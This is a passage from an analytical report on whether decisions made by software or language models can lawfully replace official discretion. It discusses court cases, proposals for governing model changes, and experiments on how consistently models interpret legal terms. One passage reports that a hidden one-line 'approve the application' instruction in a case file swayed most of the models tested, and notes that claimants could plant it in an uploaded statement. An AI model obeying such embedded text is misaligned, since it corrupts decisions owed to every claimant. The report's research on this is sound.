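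Under this test, an agency could program its software to refuse the overpayment waiver to claimants with more than $5,000 in savings. But the agency would be fettering its discretion if a claimant had no way to explain that $6,000 in the bank was for a child's funeral.

Sales fears that officials will come to follow an algorithm's result without thinking. He suggests it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. The software might then be allowed only to assist, for example by flagging cases that need a closer look. Officials who use it would have to show that their oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the result, and that they had considered all the relevant data. An official in New South Wales who approved thousands of bank orders from one daily report would probably not meet that standard, although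 the Ombudsman accepted the latest version of the process.

Sales also gives reasons to automate. English courts increasingly value consistent policies, and people sometimes have a right to have an agency decide their application under its published policy. Software could help by applying the policy the same way to everyone, but the agency must still be able to make exceptions.

His argument fits rule-based software and simple statistical models best. He describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria, and says that AI is not currently well adapted to judging whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community". These terms are evaluative, so the judgement he wants to protect includes more than choosing between lawful outcomes. He cites no test results for the claim about AI, and its wording is almost unchanged from an earlier lecture, Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review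 Methodology in the Automated State*, although language models had improved considerably since then.

A language model could read the explanation about the funeral and recommend a waiver, so using one need not fetter discretion. An agency could test this by running the same file with and without the explanation. If the recommendation never changed, or if the agency had instructed the model to refuse everyone above the savings limit, the model would be no better than a fixed rule. Even if the model responded well to the explanation, the separate objection that Parliament gave the power to a particular official would remain.

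The two lectures also differ on systems that nobody can explain. In 2024 Sales suggested that courts might have to presume a decision made by such a system unlawful and send it back to a human official. In 2025 he left this out and proposed that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, the authority should have to explain how its system works and what results it produces. This would still significantly help claimants, who normally have to prove their case with little access to the evidence.

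If one automated decision is unlawful, thousands of others may be too. Sales suggests that courts should give agencies time to correct a generally effective system instead of making them scrap it. He would also be more willing to extend the usual three-month limit for bringing a claim, because finding out how a system works can take longer. These are a judge's views, given in lectures, and do not bind any court.

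### Software-assisted refusals in Canada

Canadian visa officers use a tool called Chinook, which displays details from many applications in a spreadsheet and can supply standard wording for refusals. The immigration department says Chinook does not use AI or make decisions. Lawyers for rejected applicants suspect it encourages officers to refuse people without reading their files properly.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision was based on AI. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the input. It held that the only question was whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, regardless of any use of AI, and it upheld the refusal.

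This approach has the advantage of judging people and machines by the same standard. But an officer who clicked on a standard paragraph after ten seconds could leave much the same record as one who had spent an hour on the file. Language models worsen this problem because they can write detailed, plausible reasons for either result. A court that reviews only the written reasons may be unable to tell whether the officer considered the application. It would need other evidence, such as how long the file was open and how often officers reject the software's suggestions.

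Canadian judges have been stricter when the government hid how it obtained its evidence. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), a tribunal had taken refugee status away from two women from Somalia after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition, which is known to make more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The Federal Court set the decision aside because the tribunal had let the government keep its method secret without proper justification. Whether two photographs show the same person is a question of fact, so the case did not involve discretion in the strict sense.

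### Invented case law in an Indian tax assessment

A 2025 ruling from India dealt with citations of nonexistent court decisions, a mistake typical of language models. A tax officer had cited three such decisions to support assessing the income of KMG Wires, a manufacturer, at about 279 million rupees. The company had declared about 31 million.

The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment and ordered a new one. It warned officials who exercise quasi-judicial powers to check AI results before relying on them. The officer had also disallowed some purchases, saying that a supplier had not answered an official inquiry, although the supplier had replied with invoices and transport records.

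Assessing tax is normally a bound decision, since the law does not let an officer choose what a company owes. In this case, the officer still had to interpret the law and weigh the evidence, and failed at both. An agency could easily catch a citation to a nonexistent case, since checking takes minutes. An ignored reply from a supplier is harder to detect because the assessment can look complete without it.

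### What decided the cases

The table sorts fourteen of these rulings by the issue that mainly decided the outcome.

| Deciding issue | Rulings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person or a machine had made a decision | *Pintarich*; SCHUFA | 2 |
| Whether people could learn how the system worked | Rome 2017; Italian judgments 2270 and 8472; French decision; BOSCO; *Barre*; Austrian phone contract | 7 |
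| Whether the underlying rule was rational | *Johnson*; Pantellerisco | 2 |
| Whether the reasons and evidence were adequate | *Haghshenas*; KMG Wires | 2 |
| Whether officials had to assess each case | Rome 2018 | 1 |

None of these rulings depended on whether the law allowed a choice between lawful results. The 2018 ruling in Rome came closest, but it required individual assessment even in a procedure that the Council of State later treated as suitable for automation. The American benefits cases mostly concerned notice, hearings, poor data and plain errors.

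These proportions do not generalize to all automated decisions. The fourteen rulings are well known because they raised new legal questions, and a different selection would give different numbers. Few people sue over a small benefit, especially if they do not know that software decided their claim. Agencies also settle or concede cases they expect to lose, as Australia did with Deanna Amato's Robodebt claim, so courts may never rule on the clearest mistakes.

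The count may also understate the importance of the line between ministerial and discretionary acts. A German authority that obeys § 35a will not automate a discretionary permit, so nobody will sue it for that. Judges also tend to decide cases on the narrowest sufficient ground. The Italian ministry could not explain its postings, for example, so the teachers could win without a ruling on how much discretion software may exercise.

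## Whether a language model's reading of a rule can be a ministerial act

Many of these rulings concerned software that applied conditions people had written in advance and could read in the code. A language model instead interprets a term such as "good cause" anew in each case. Whether its answer can be a ministerial act depends on whether the model finds what the law already requires or chooses between possible readings. If the model chooses, somebody should be answerable for the choice.

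### Leaving a term open in the code

Rule-based software can treat a term as doubtful instead of giving it a fixed definition. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built a legal reasoning program called s(LAW) and tested it on the rules for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. A child can qualify by living near the school, which normally means in the same district. A child from another district can also count as near in a case of *force majeure*, roughly an unforeseeable event beyond anyone's control, but the rules do not list these events.

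In plain English, the program contains four statements:

1. A child in the school's district is near the school.
2. A child in another district is near the school if there is *force majeure*.
3. There is *force majeure* if nothing establishes that there is none.
4. There is no *force majeure* if nothing establishes that there is.

The last two statements are deliberately circular. If the program assumes *force majeure*, statement 4 does not apply, and if it assumes the opposite, statement 3 does not apply. In both cases this leaves nothing to contradict the assumption, so the program works out the result under each.

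In one test case, a child from a large family has the required English certificate but lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. The child gets a place only if there is *force majeure*. The program prints its reasons, including the line "it is assumed that 'force_majeure' holds", so an official can see which question remains. Another child, who lacks the English certificate, does not get a place either way, so nobody needs to settle what *force majeure* means.

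s(LAW) handles discretion in the same way. Each school may award some points by its own criterion, so the program produces one result with the criterion and one without. It also excludes unlawful criteria. In the example, a school may favour foreign pupils to promote diversity but may not favour an ethnic group, because that would be racial discrimination. The school then chooses among the lawful results.

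Printing two results shows that a question is unsettled, but not who may settle it. As Arias and colleagues explain, Spanish courts can check whether an official applied *force majeure* correctly, but cannot replace a school's choice between lawful criteria. The program also cannot determine whether a particular flood counts as *force majeure*. For the unemployment claim, it might report that the worker qualifies if the supervisor's shouting was compelling, and leave an examiner to decide whether it was.

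Language models can help write such programs. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which encodes articles of the Italian penal code, notes that they can translate legal text directly into this kind of logic. If an agency used a model only for translation, officials could correct the model's reading of the law before it affected anyone, and the same code would then apply to every claimant. If the model instead reads each claim and writes the answer, officials have no such code to correct.

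### If the law has one right answer

If "good cause" has one correct meaning, as *Loper Bright* holds for federal statutes and German courts hold for most evaluative terms, the law leaves no choice about whether the worker qualifies. The decision is then ministerial whether an examiner, a judge or a model makes it. The Treasurer's duty in *Roberts* was ministerial even though he had to interpret a statute to perform it.

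Spanish planning licences fit this view. Arias and colleagues write that checking a project against planning law can require complex interpretation, but that the city council must grant the licence if the project complies. The council may not add requirements or refuse a building for political reasons.

The argument is convincing about what the applicant is entitled to, but it does not show that the model has found the right answer. An auditor can check the number of weeks worked by counting them again, but checking a finding on good cause requires interpreting the term again, and the auditor could also be wrong. Moreover, under American cases such as *Decatur*, a duty that depends on a doubtful reading of the law is not ministerial, even if the official reads the law correctly.

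The view therefore works best for plain cases. If the employer had stopped paying wages, hardly anyone would deny that the worker had good cause to quit, and a model that gave that answer would be applying the law much as a calculator does. The case of the shouting supervisor is harder because careful readers of New Jersey's definition could disagree about it.

### If readers can reasonably differ

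On a second view, a model that settles such a case makes a choice that no accountable person has made. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model gives one answer without the deliberation and argument through which people normally settle the term's meaning.

A term can be open because it has several distinct meanings or because its one meaning has an unclear boundary. "Compelling" is open in both ways. It might cover only danger to a worker's health, or humiliation as well. Even if humiliation counts, somebody has to decide how much of it a worker must put up with. If a model refuses the claim, the refusal letter might not show whether the model applied the narrow meaning or applied the wide one and classed this supervisor's shouting as too mild.

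People settle open terms constantly, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways. A model is cheap and always available, so any tendency in its readings affects many cases. People may also treat its confident prose as the final answer instead of as one opinion. Finally, a court or an agency normally settles a term through a procedure and under its own name, and others can appeal or publish a rival view, whereas the engineers who trained the model never had to defend a reading of "compelling" to anyone in New Jersey.

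A yes-or-no answer can also make a borderline case look clear. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under that rule, but a yes-or-no answer does not record that doubt.

These criticisms partly apply to older software and to people too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online tool from the US tax agency that asks taxpayers whether an expense is "necessary" and accepts only yes or no. They accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. An agency could instruct the model to report each plausible reading and pass the file to an examiner, much as s(LAW) prints its assumption. But the model would first have to detect that the term had more than one plausible reading.

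Supporters of the one-right-answer view can also dispute the premise. Disagreement between careful readers, such as the two solicitors in *Kadrie*, shows that the answer is doubtful, but not that the law permits both answers. The worker, though, faces much the same practical problem on either theory. The agency has refused $12,480 because of a contestable reading, and the worker cannot find out who adopted it.

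### Reasons that nobody reached

A model could write that the shouting was not compelling because the worker had never complained to management. That might be a good reason, but perhaps nobody at the agency considered it. Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that in many cases the law should require a person to form the reasons in response to the claimant's arguments, not just require the agency to supply reasons.

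Pasquale, an American law professor, relies on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. A minister had to consider public submissions about a proposed bridge before deciding whether to protect land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The minister relied on a summary of the submissions. The judges held that staff could help find out what the submissions contained, but the minister had to understand and evaluate them personally.

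Pasquale gives two reasons for rejecting the argument that a model does what a judge's law clerk does when drafting an opinion. A clerk knows something of the world in which the dispute arose and can grasp what losing would mean to the person, whereas a model predicts the next token. And where the law requires the decision-maker to consider the arguments, a clerk's thinking would not satisfy that duty either.

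The point about the decision-maker's duty is stronger, because it would hold even if models came to understand people perfectly. But it depends on the statute. The act in *Tickner* expressly required the minister to consider the submissions, and an unemployment statute may not impose a comparable duty on an examiner. Pasquale mentions a case with more than 700 pages of submissions and concedes that this duty does not require a minister to read every page, as long as the minister considers the core arguments.

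Pasquale would allow automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as red-light camera tickets and sport fishing licences, provided that people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. Many ministerial acts would qualify, but counting the New Jersey worker's weeks might not, because the stakes are high even though the count is simple.

American agencies must also give the true reasons for their actions and may not invent plausible ones afterwards, as Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* An agency can check a model's stated reasons to some extent. If the model wrote that the worker lost for not complaining to management, staff could add a complaint to a copy of the file and run the model on it. If the model still ruled against the worker, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

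### If people made the choice earlier

A third view is that people chose the reading before the claim arrived, when they picked the model, wrote its instructions and decided what guidance to give it. A similar idea underlies Austria's test of the authority's will.

American officials tried to deny responsibility for such a choice in a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public programmes. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, did most of the selecting. Federal judge McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes how they chose the grants.

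One of the officials, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants after identifying them as related to DEI.

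The government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this because officials had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review. McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The notices carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, who had objected to some of the cancellations and did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf". The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, and the NEH has begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

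The ruling is good authority for holding officials responsible for a reading they obtained from a model. But it concerned free speech and legal power, and McMahon did not consider whether applying a criterion through a model could be ministerial. The facts also weaken the idea that people chose the reading beforehand. Fox made the criterion extremely broad by choosing the phrase "at all", but no official had considered or decided whether restoring a Dutch house promotes diversity, even though officials can be responsible for that choice.

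Other people influence the reading even earlier, when a company trains the model. Companies often train models to follow written principles by using examples in which a person or another model has judged which of two answers fits the principles better. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses research that found that, in a large share of these examples, the principles conflict or none is decisive, so whoever judges must use discretion. Those judging sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer. A company's published principles can therefore differ from those its training enforces. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this discretion with that of judges in court, which legal systems have long tried to structure and make transparent. An agency that buys a model acquires the results of these judgements, usually without being able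 to examine them.

### Guidance as a rule

If the real choice lies in the instructions, an agency could write them as carefully as it writes regulations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The first is to revise vague rules until a panel of models disagrees less about how to apply them, which the paper compares to an agency making detailed regulations under a broad statute. The second is to tell the models which method of interpretation to use, much as courts rely on established principles for reading statutes. Both methods made the models' judgements significantly more consistent.

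Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that rewriting a rule until models agree on its meaning treats disagreement as a fault to remove. They argue that models may disagree about a vague rule because reasonable people do too. Rewriting the rule would hide the choice between readings, and the models' agreement could make one contestable reading look like the only possible one.

The objection is strong when a contractor adjusts a prompt in private, because the contractor has a reason to prefer whichever wording produces the fewest disagreements. It is weaker when an agency with rulemaking power publishes the wording, explains it and invites criticism. The agency still removes an ambiguity, but people can see and challenge the reading it chose.

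Published guidance makes later decisions ministerial only to the extent that it settles them. Suppose the New Jersey agency adopted a rule that a supervisor's abuse is good cause if it happened on at least three days and the worker reported it to the employer. A model that finds abuse on three dates and an email to the personnel office has little left to interpret. But if the supervisor owned the business, the worker had nobody else to tell. The guidance does not cover that situation, so a model that decided the claim would again be supplying the missing meaning. Such a claim should go to an official, who could also ask the agency to amend the guidance.

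### When a new model changes the rule

Treating the choice of model as part of the rule is awkward because replacing the model then changes the rule, and agencies replace models much more often than they amend regulations. Suppose 10,000 workers a year claim benefits, saying that a supervisor's conduct drove them to quit. The old model approves 62% of these claims and its replacement approves 48%. Nobody has changed the statute, the guidance or the prompt, yet 1,400 fewer people a year will receive benefits.

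US federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before they amend a binding rule. Caputo argues that a "material model change" can amend the rule in fact and should trigger new process. Four factors would help to identify one:

- Outcomes: whether approval rates, or their distribution across protected groups, move by more than a threshold set in advance.
- Reasoning: whether different factors now drive the answers, such as medical evidence instead of work history.
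- Population: whether the system has become worse for one group, even if it is more accurate overall.
- Architecture: whether the agency has switched to a different kind of model or has only retrained the old one.

When the model changes, the agency should run the old and new models on the same files and count the decisions that differ. Comparing approval rates is not enough. If the new model refused 80 claims that the old one had approved, and approved 80 that the old one had refused, the rate would stay the same while 160 people got a different answer. The agency's contract must also bar the supplier from updating the model without notice, so that the agency knows when to make the comparison.

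After a material change, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effects and update what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, a record of the system's purpose, tests, known weaknesses and past versions. This would be less work than a full round of public comments, and more significant changes would require more of the agency. Caputo compares the trigger to an existing doctrine that requires an agency to invite comments again if its final rule differs from the proposal in ways people could not have anticipated.

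Caputo leaves the boundary between the lighter duty and the full one unclear. The proposal requires only notice and an explanation for a material change, but Caputo also writes that a change that materially alters the standard should go through the ordinary process for amending rules. The boundary matters because the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts cannot require an agency to take comments before changing an interpretive rule, one that only explains what the law already means, unless the statute on procedure requires it. Caputo answers that the substance of the change determines which duty applies. But an agency could still argue that its new model only interprets "good cause" better than the old one did. A court would then have to decide whether reading the term is interpretation or a choice, the question that treating the model as a rule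 seemed to avoid.

### Running the model more than once

Randomness in a language model's output can lead to different results for two claimants with identical files. If the model grants a certain claim in 95% of runs, the chance that one of them wins and the other loses is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

An agency can reduce the chance that two identical claimants get different results by running the model five times and following the majority. The majority result is a refusal only if at least three of the five runs produce one, which happens about 0.12% of the time. The chance of different results then falls to 2 × 0.9988 × 0.0012, or about 0.2%. The improvement is much smaller in closer cases.

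| Model grants the claim in | Different results, one run each | Different results, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of runs | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 80% of runs | 32% | 11% |
| 60% of runs | 48% | 43% |

Voting makes the model's more common answer win more often, whether or not that answer is right. If the law required the agency to refuse the claim in the first row, a single run would get it right 5% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs would get it right about 0.1% of the time. Voting would also make errors harder to notice. If the law has one right answer, different results on identical files prove that at least one is wrong. Voting would make those differences rarer, and repeated errors that match can be mistaken for certainty.

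To measure correctness, the agency would need files for which it already knew the right answer. It could get the number of weeks worked from verified pay records. But people would have to interpret "good cause" for each file, so the test would measure how well the model agreed with them.

A language model with most of its randomness turned off will nearly always give the same answer for the same file, but two people in the same situation seldom write the same statement. One worker might write, "My supervisor screamed at me every day and I couldn't take any more." Another who was treated the same way might write, "I resigned because of ongoing problems with my supervisor's manner."

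Suppose the model would grant the first claim in 55% of runs and the second in 45%. With the randomness on, the two workers would get different results about half the time. With it off, the first would always win and the second would always lose, so a slight effect of wording would decide the result every time. Taking the majority result over many runs would tend to do the same. This sensitivity to wording is one reason to test models before relying on them for legal meaning. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments that courts should not treat models as authorities on how people ordinarily use words.

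The agency could ask every claimant the same specific questions, such as how often the supervisor shouted and whether anyone else heard it. This would help people who write vaguely or in a second language. But somebody would have to choose the questions, and a worker whose supervisor never shouted but sat beside them in silence for an hour each day might find that none of the questions applied.

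## Experiments on language models that interpret legal rules

Researchers have measured how much a model's answer changes when the same facts are worded differently. They have also tested whether sympathy sways models and what models do when a rule doesn't address a case. Sometimes they have given people the same task. Recent models apply clear rules to stated facts very reliably, often more consistently than people do. They do less well at judging whether evidence is good enough. When a rule can be read in more than one way, most models may choose the same reading even when trained people disagree.

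### Changes of wording and repeated runs

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether language models interpret the words of an insurance policy as ordinary people do. In one of their 138 short disputes, a car policy covers "accessories" and a minor accident damages the driver's satellite navigation unit. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study.

The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine forms. For example, they swapped the order of the options or asked whether the driver was *not* covered. None of these changes should affect the result, but it stayed the same across all nine forms for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the simplest form.

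GPT-4 was the most consistent. It gave the same result in at least eight forms for 68 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the simplest form correctly predicted the majority view among people 83% of the time. Always predicting that the policy paid would have been right 61% of the time.

These scores come from older models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the others were small or had only basic training. The researchers chose them to test a claim by some judges and scholars that reading vast amounts of text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning. Each model also had to answer without first working through the problem. Some forms of the question would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that the driver is not covered.

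Earlier tests had found the same weakness in fewer disputes. Waldon and colleagues changed models' verdicts in two disputes by subtly editing the prompt. Choi reworded each of five contract questions 2,000 times and found the answers considerably sensitive to the wording. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein re-examined experiments published by supporters of AI interpretation and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input often altered the outcome of a case. Someone who wants a particular result can therefore keep rewording the question until the model gives it. An agency under pressure to cut spending could do this with the prompt for "good cause".

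Models can also give different answers to identically worded questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions with a model's help, based on US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked each question 20 times with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. One possible cause is that the companies' servers do the arithmetic in varying orders, which produces tiny rounding differences.

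A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments or interests differently from one run to the next. All three models gave unstable answers to one question about whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, and "necessary" is an evaluative term. The models date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how often current models contradict themselves.

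*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a more recent test that includes the newer GPT-5-mini, found less sensitivity on a different task. It used American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a system that gives a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

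Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but on new complaints no gap in payment rates exceeded half a percentage point. Changing a relevant fact had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

A disagreement rate of 6% can still be serious if few people win. Suppose 9% of complaints win money in each style, and two styles lead to different decisions for 6% of complaints. Half of those, or 3% of all complaints, win in the first style and lose in the second. A third of the people who won in the first style would therefore have lost if they had written in the second.

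Priest also had a model put every complaint into plain, neutral language before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other models checked the original rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, although decisions also varied among versions that neither had flagged.

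### Calculations, thresholds and documents

Agencies can already automate calculations with ordinary software, so a model has to match that software's accuracy rather than an official's. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests models on completing US tax returns and compares the main lines with results verified by a conventional tax program. The standard is therefore 100%, since a model that got 99 returns in 100 right would be a poor replacement for a program that gets them all right.

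Even a calculation has a single answer only after someone has settled the facts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) includes a test on how much property a bankrupt couple would lose to their creditors. To make the answer definite, the researchers specified that the two were married, had filed jointly, had both chosen the federal rules and owned everything in equal shares. They also specified that the property list was complete and that each item counted as indivisible. An ordinary program could then compute the right answer. In a real bankruptcy, an official would have to establish those facts from the file.

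In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested thresholds and evidence in the same experiment on eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. One rule required a credit score of at least 680 for a loan, so an applicant with 672 should be refused but the same applicant with 700 should get the loan. When a decisive fact changed in this way, the models gave the right answer 97% to 100% of the time in four financial and medical scenarios. Three models also applied unfamiliar thresholds, such as 723, without a mistake.

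The models did much worse in two scenarios about students appealing against grades, which depended on whether the student had adequate documents. After the decisive fact changed, the models were right only 44% and 55% of the time. Chun and Elkins, who had independently agreed on the correct answers, attribute the errors to difficulty in interpreting the rules for those scenarios. The university's rules left no choice once the documents were adequate, so a ban on automating discretion would not have covered the step where the models failed most often.

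A model can instead translate the rules into code. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used GPT-4o to help translate US tax provisions into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. GPT-4o struggled to find a contradiction in the law without expert guidance, and adding the Prolog rules to its prompt did not help significantly. The researchers concluded that reliable detection needed a conventional logic program. GPT-4o is now old, so a newer model might find the contradiction unaided.

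The same kind of code can check an agency's explanations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for food aid in California that combines encoded eligibility rules with records of contested decisions. If a notice cites income as the reason for a refusal, a program can check whether the rules and the applicant's recorded income support that reason. The check would be less useful for a reason that requires judgment, such as "the applicant did not cooperate".

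### Rules against sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done. Posner and Saran could not make it behave like the judges by changing the prompt.

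A sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on which place's law applied to a passenger's injury in a friend's car. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 was right every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

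GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows that a model can apply a flexible term correctly. But the researchers could score the answers only because the standard had a correct answer on the facts they gave. Their test cases are closer to the New Jersey example of the worker whose employer stopped paying wages than to that of the worker whose supervisor shouted.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of about 50,000 decisions on six short cases by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied much less than the people's. But the models largely ignored justice when prompted to follow the law and disregarded the law when prompted to do justice, while people balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to consider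 sympathy or to predict what a judge would do.

This could be a serious fault in decisions on hardship waivers, where both considerations are relevant. If models behave as they did in that experiment, a prompt that stresses recovering debts could lead them to refuse nearly everyone, and one that stresses compassion could lead them to grant nearly everyone a waiver. The decisions would be consistent, but the person who wrote the prompt would have largely determined them.

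Sympathy should not affect a decision when it is legally irrelevant. Chun and Elkins added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length to each case. The stories changed the models' approval rates by 0.1 percentage points on average. In a separate set of immigration cases, they changed approval rates by 0.8 points, and an asylum seeker's account of torture had no effect on decisions about a filing deadline.

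The researchers excluded immigration rules with many waivers because a personal story could properly change the legal result under those rules. Their findings therefore do not show whether models can use such a story well when the law requires it. In one less clear-cut scenario about whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The data were also consistent with no effect, but the result suggests that sympathy may influence a model more when the criterion is vague.

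Chun and Elkins estimate that emotional framing affects people about 100 times as much as it affected the models. They took the human figures from earlier research, including studies of jurors told to ignore inadmissible evidence, and did not have officials decide the same cases. Inserting a one-line instruction to approve the application, which would probably not sway a person, changed the decisions of seven of the eight models and raised approvals by 51 percentage points. A claimant might hide such a line in an uploaded statement.

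### Questions that the rule leaves open

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a test in which three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 law exam answers in Thailand. The test separated what the marking regulation prescribed from what it left open. Where the regulation prescribed how to mark, all 29 agreed within the study's margin.

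Where the regulation did not address a question, the examiners split two to one. They disagreed, for example, about whether an answer that omitted the decisive legal citation should lose marks within its grade band or drop to a lower band. Both readings were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, approached the minority's marks.

The models' agreement does not show that the majority was right. An agency that picked whichever model agreed most often with its officials would probably get the majority's reading, even though nobody had decided between the two readings. A student marked by the third examiner might have received a different mark, and would at least have had evidence that the question was open.

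Disability assessment in Poland more closely resembles a benefit claim. One kind of support depends on whether an impairment prevents someone from meeting their "basic life needs" without help. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

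The psychologists and physicians gave similar ratings of how well the people in the cases functioned. But the psychologists found that the condition was met in an average of 5.35 of their ten cases, and the physicians in 3.67. In interviews, most physicians described basic needs as things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. The models' average was 3.57, and most of them defined basic needs much as the physicians did.

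So the professions largely agreed about the facts and differed over the evaluative term. Physicians and psychologists both sit on the Polish assessment boards, where they can argue about the difference. A model used alone would have applied the narrower reading to everyone, including an autistic adult who can dress and cook but cannot explain a problem to a doctor. A model's stated definition does not always predict its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication among the basic needs but did not grant support more often.

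The sample was small, and the researchers recruited the experts partly through social media. They ran each model three times with no guidance on how to read the term. An agency could add the broader definition to the prompt and check whether the decisions changed. It would first have to choose that definition, which the physicians might oppose.

Researchers can measure how far a panel disagrees, but they need to be careful about who is on it. The measure of a rule's ambiguity that He and colleagues used, which *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) summarises, is the entropy of the verdicts given by a panel of models. If a share *p* of the panel finds that someone complied with the rule, the entropy in bits is

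−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A unanimous panel scores 0, a 9–1 split scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1. In the Thai test, the examiners' 2–1 split scores 0.92. The models score only 0.62, even if all four models outside the majority's range count as dissenters. A panel of models alone would therefore have made the regulation look clearer than the examiners' split did.

The 2026 paper also separates a rater's own uncertainty from disagreement between raters. An agency could ask each examiner and each model about the same file several times. If each examiner answers consistently but the examiners disagree with one another, more training in the existing rule may not help, and the agency may need to choose one interpretation of it.

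A model trained on past decisions may not learn how officials use their discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* studied models trained on people's judgements about safe answers and found that the models developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles. A model trained on old hardship waivers might similarly reproduce most of the outcomes but give savings, illness or children a different weight than officials did.

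Some human disagreement is error, and models can reduce that. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) and three people classified 392 conversations involving possible harm. The models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories. Where most of the models disagreed with most of the people, the researchers found that the people had made systematic mistakes, such as picking one category when several applied. An examiner who forgets one of New Jersey's conditions is making this kind of mistake, but one who thinks humiliation can be compelling may not be.

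### Recovering what a contract left out

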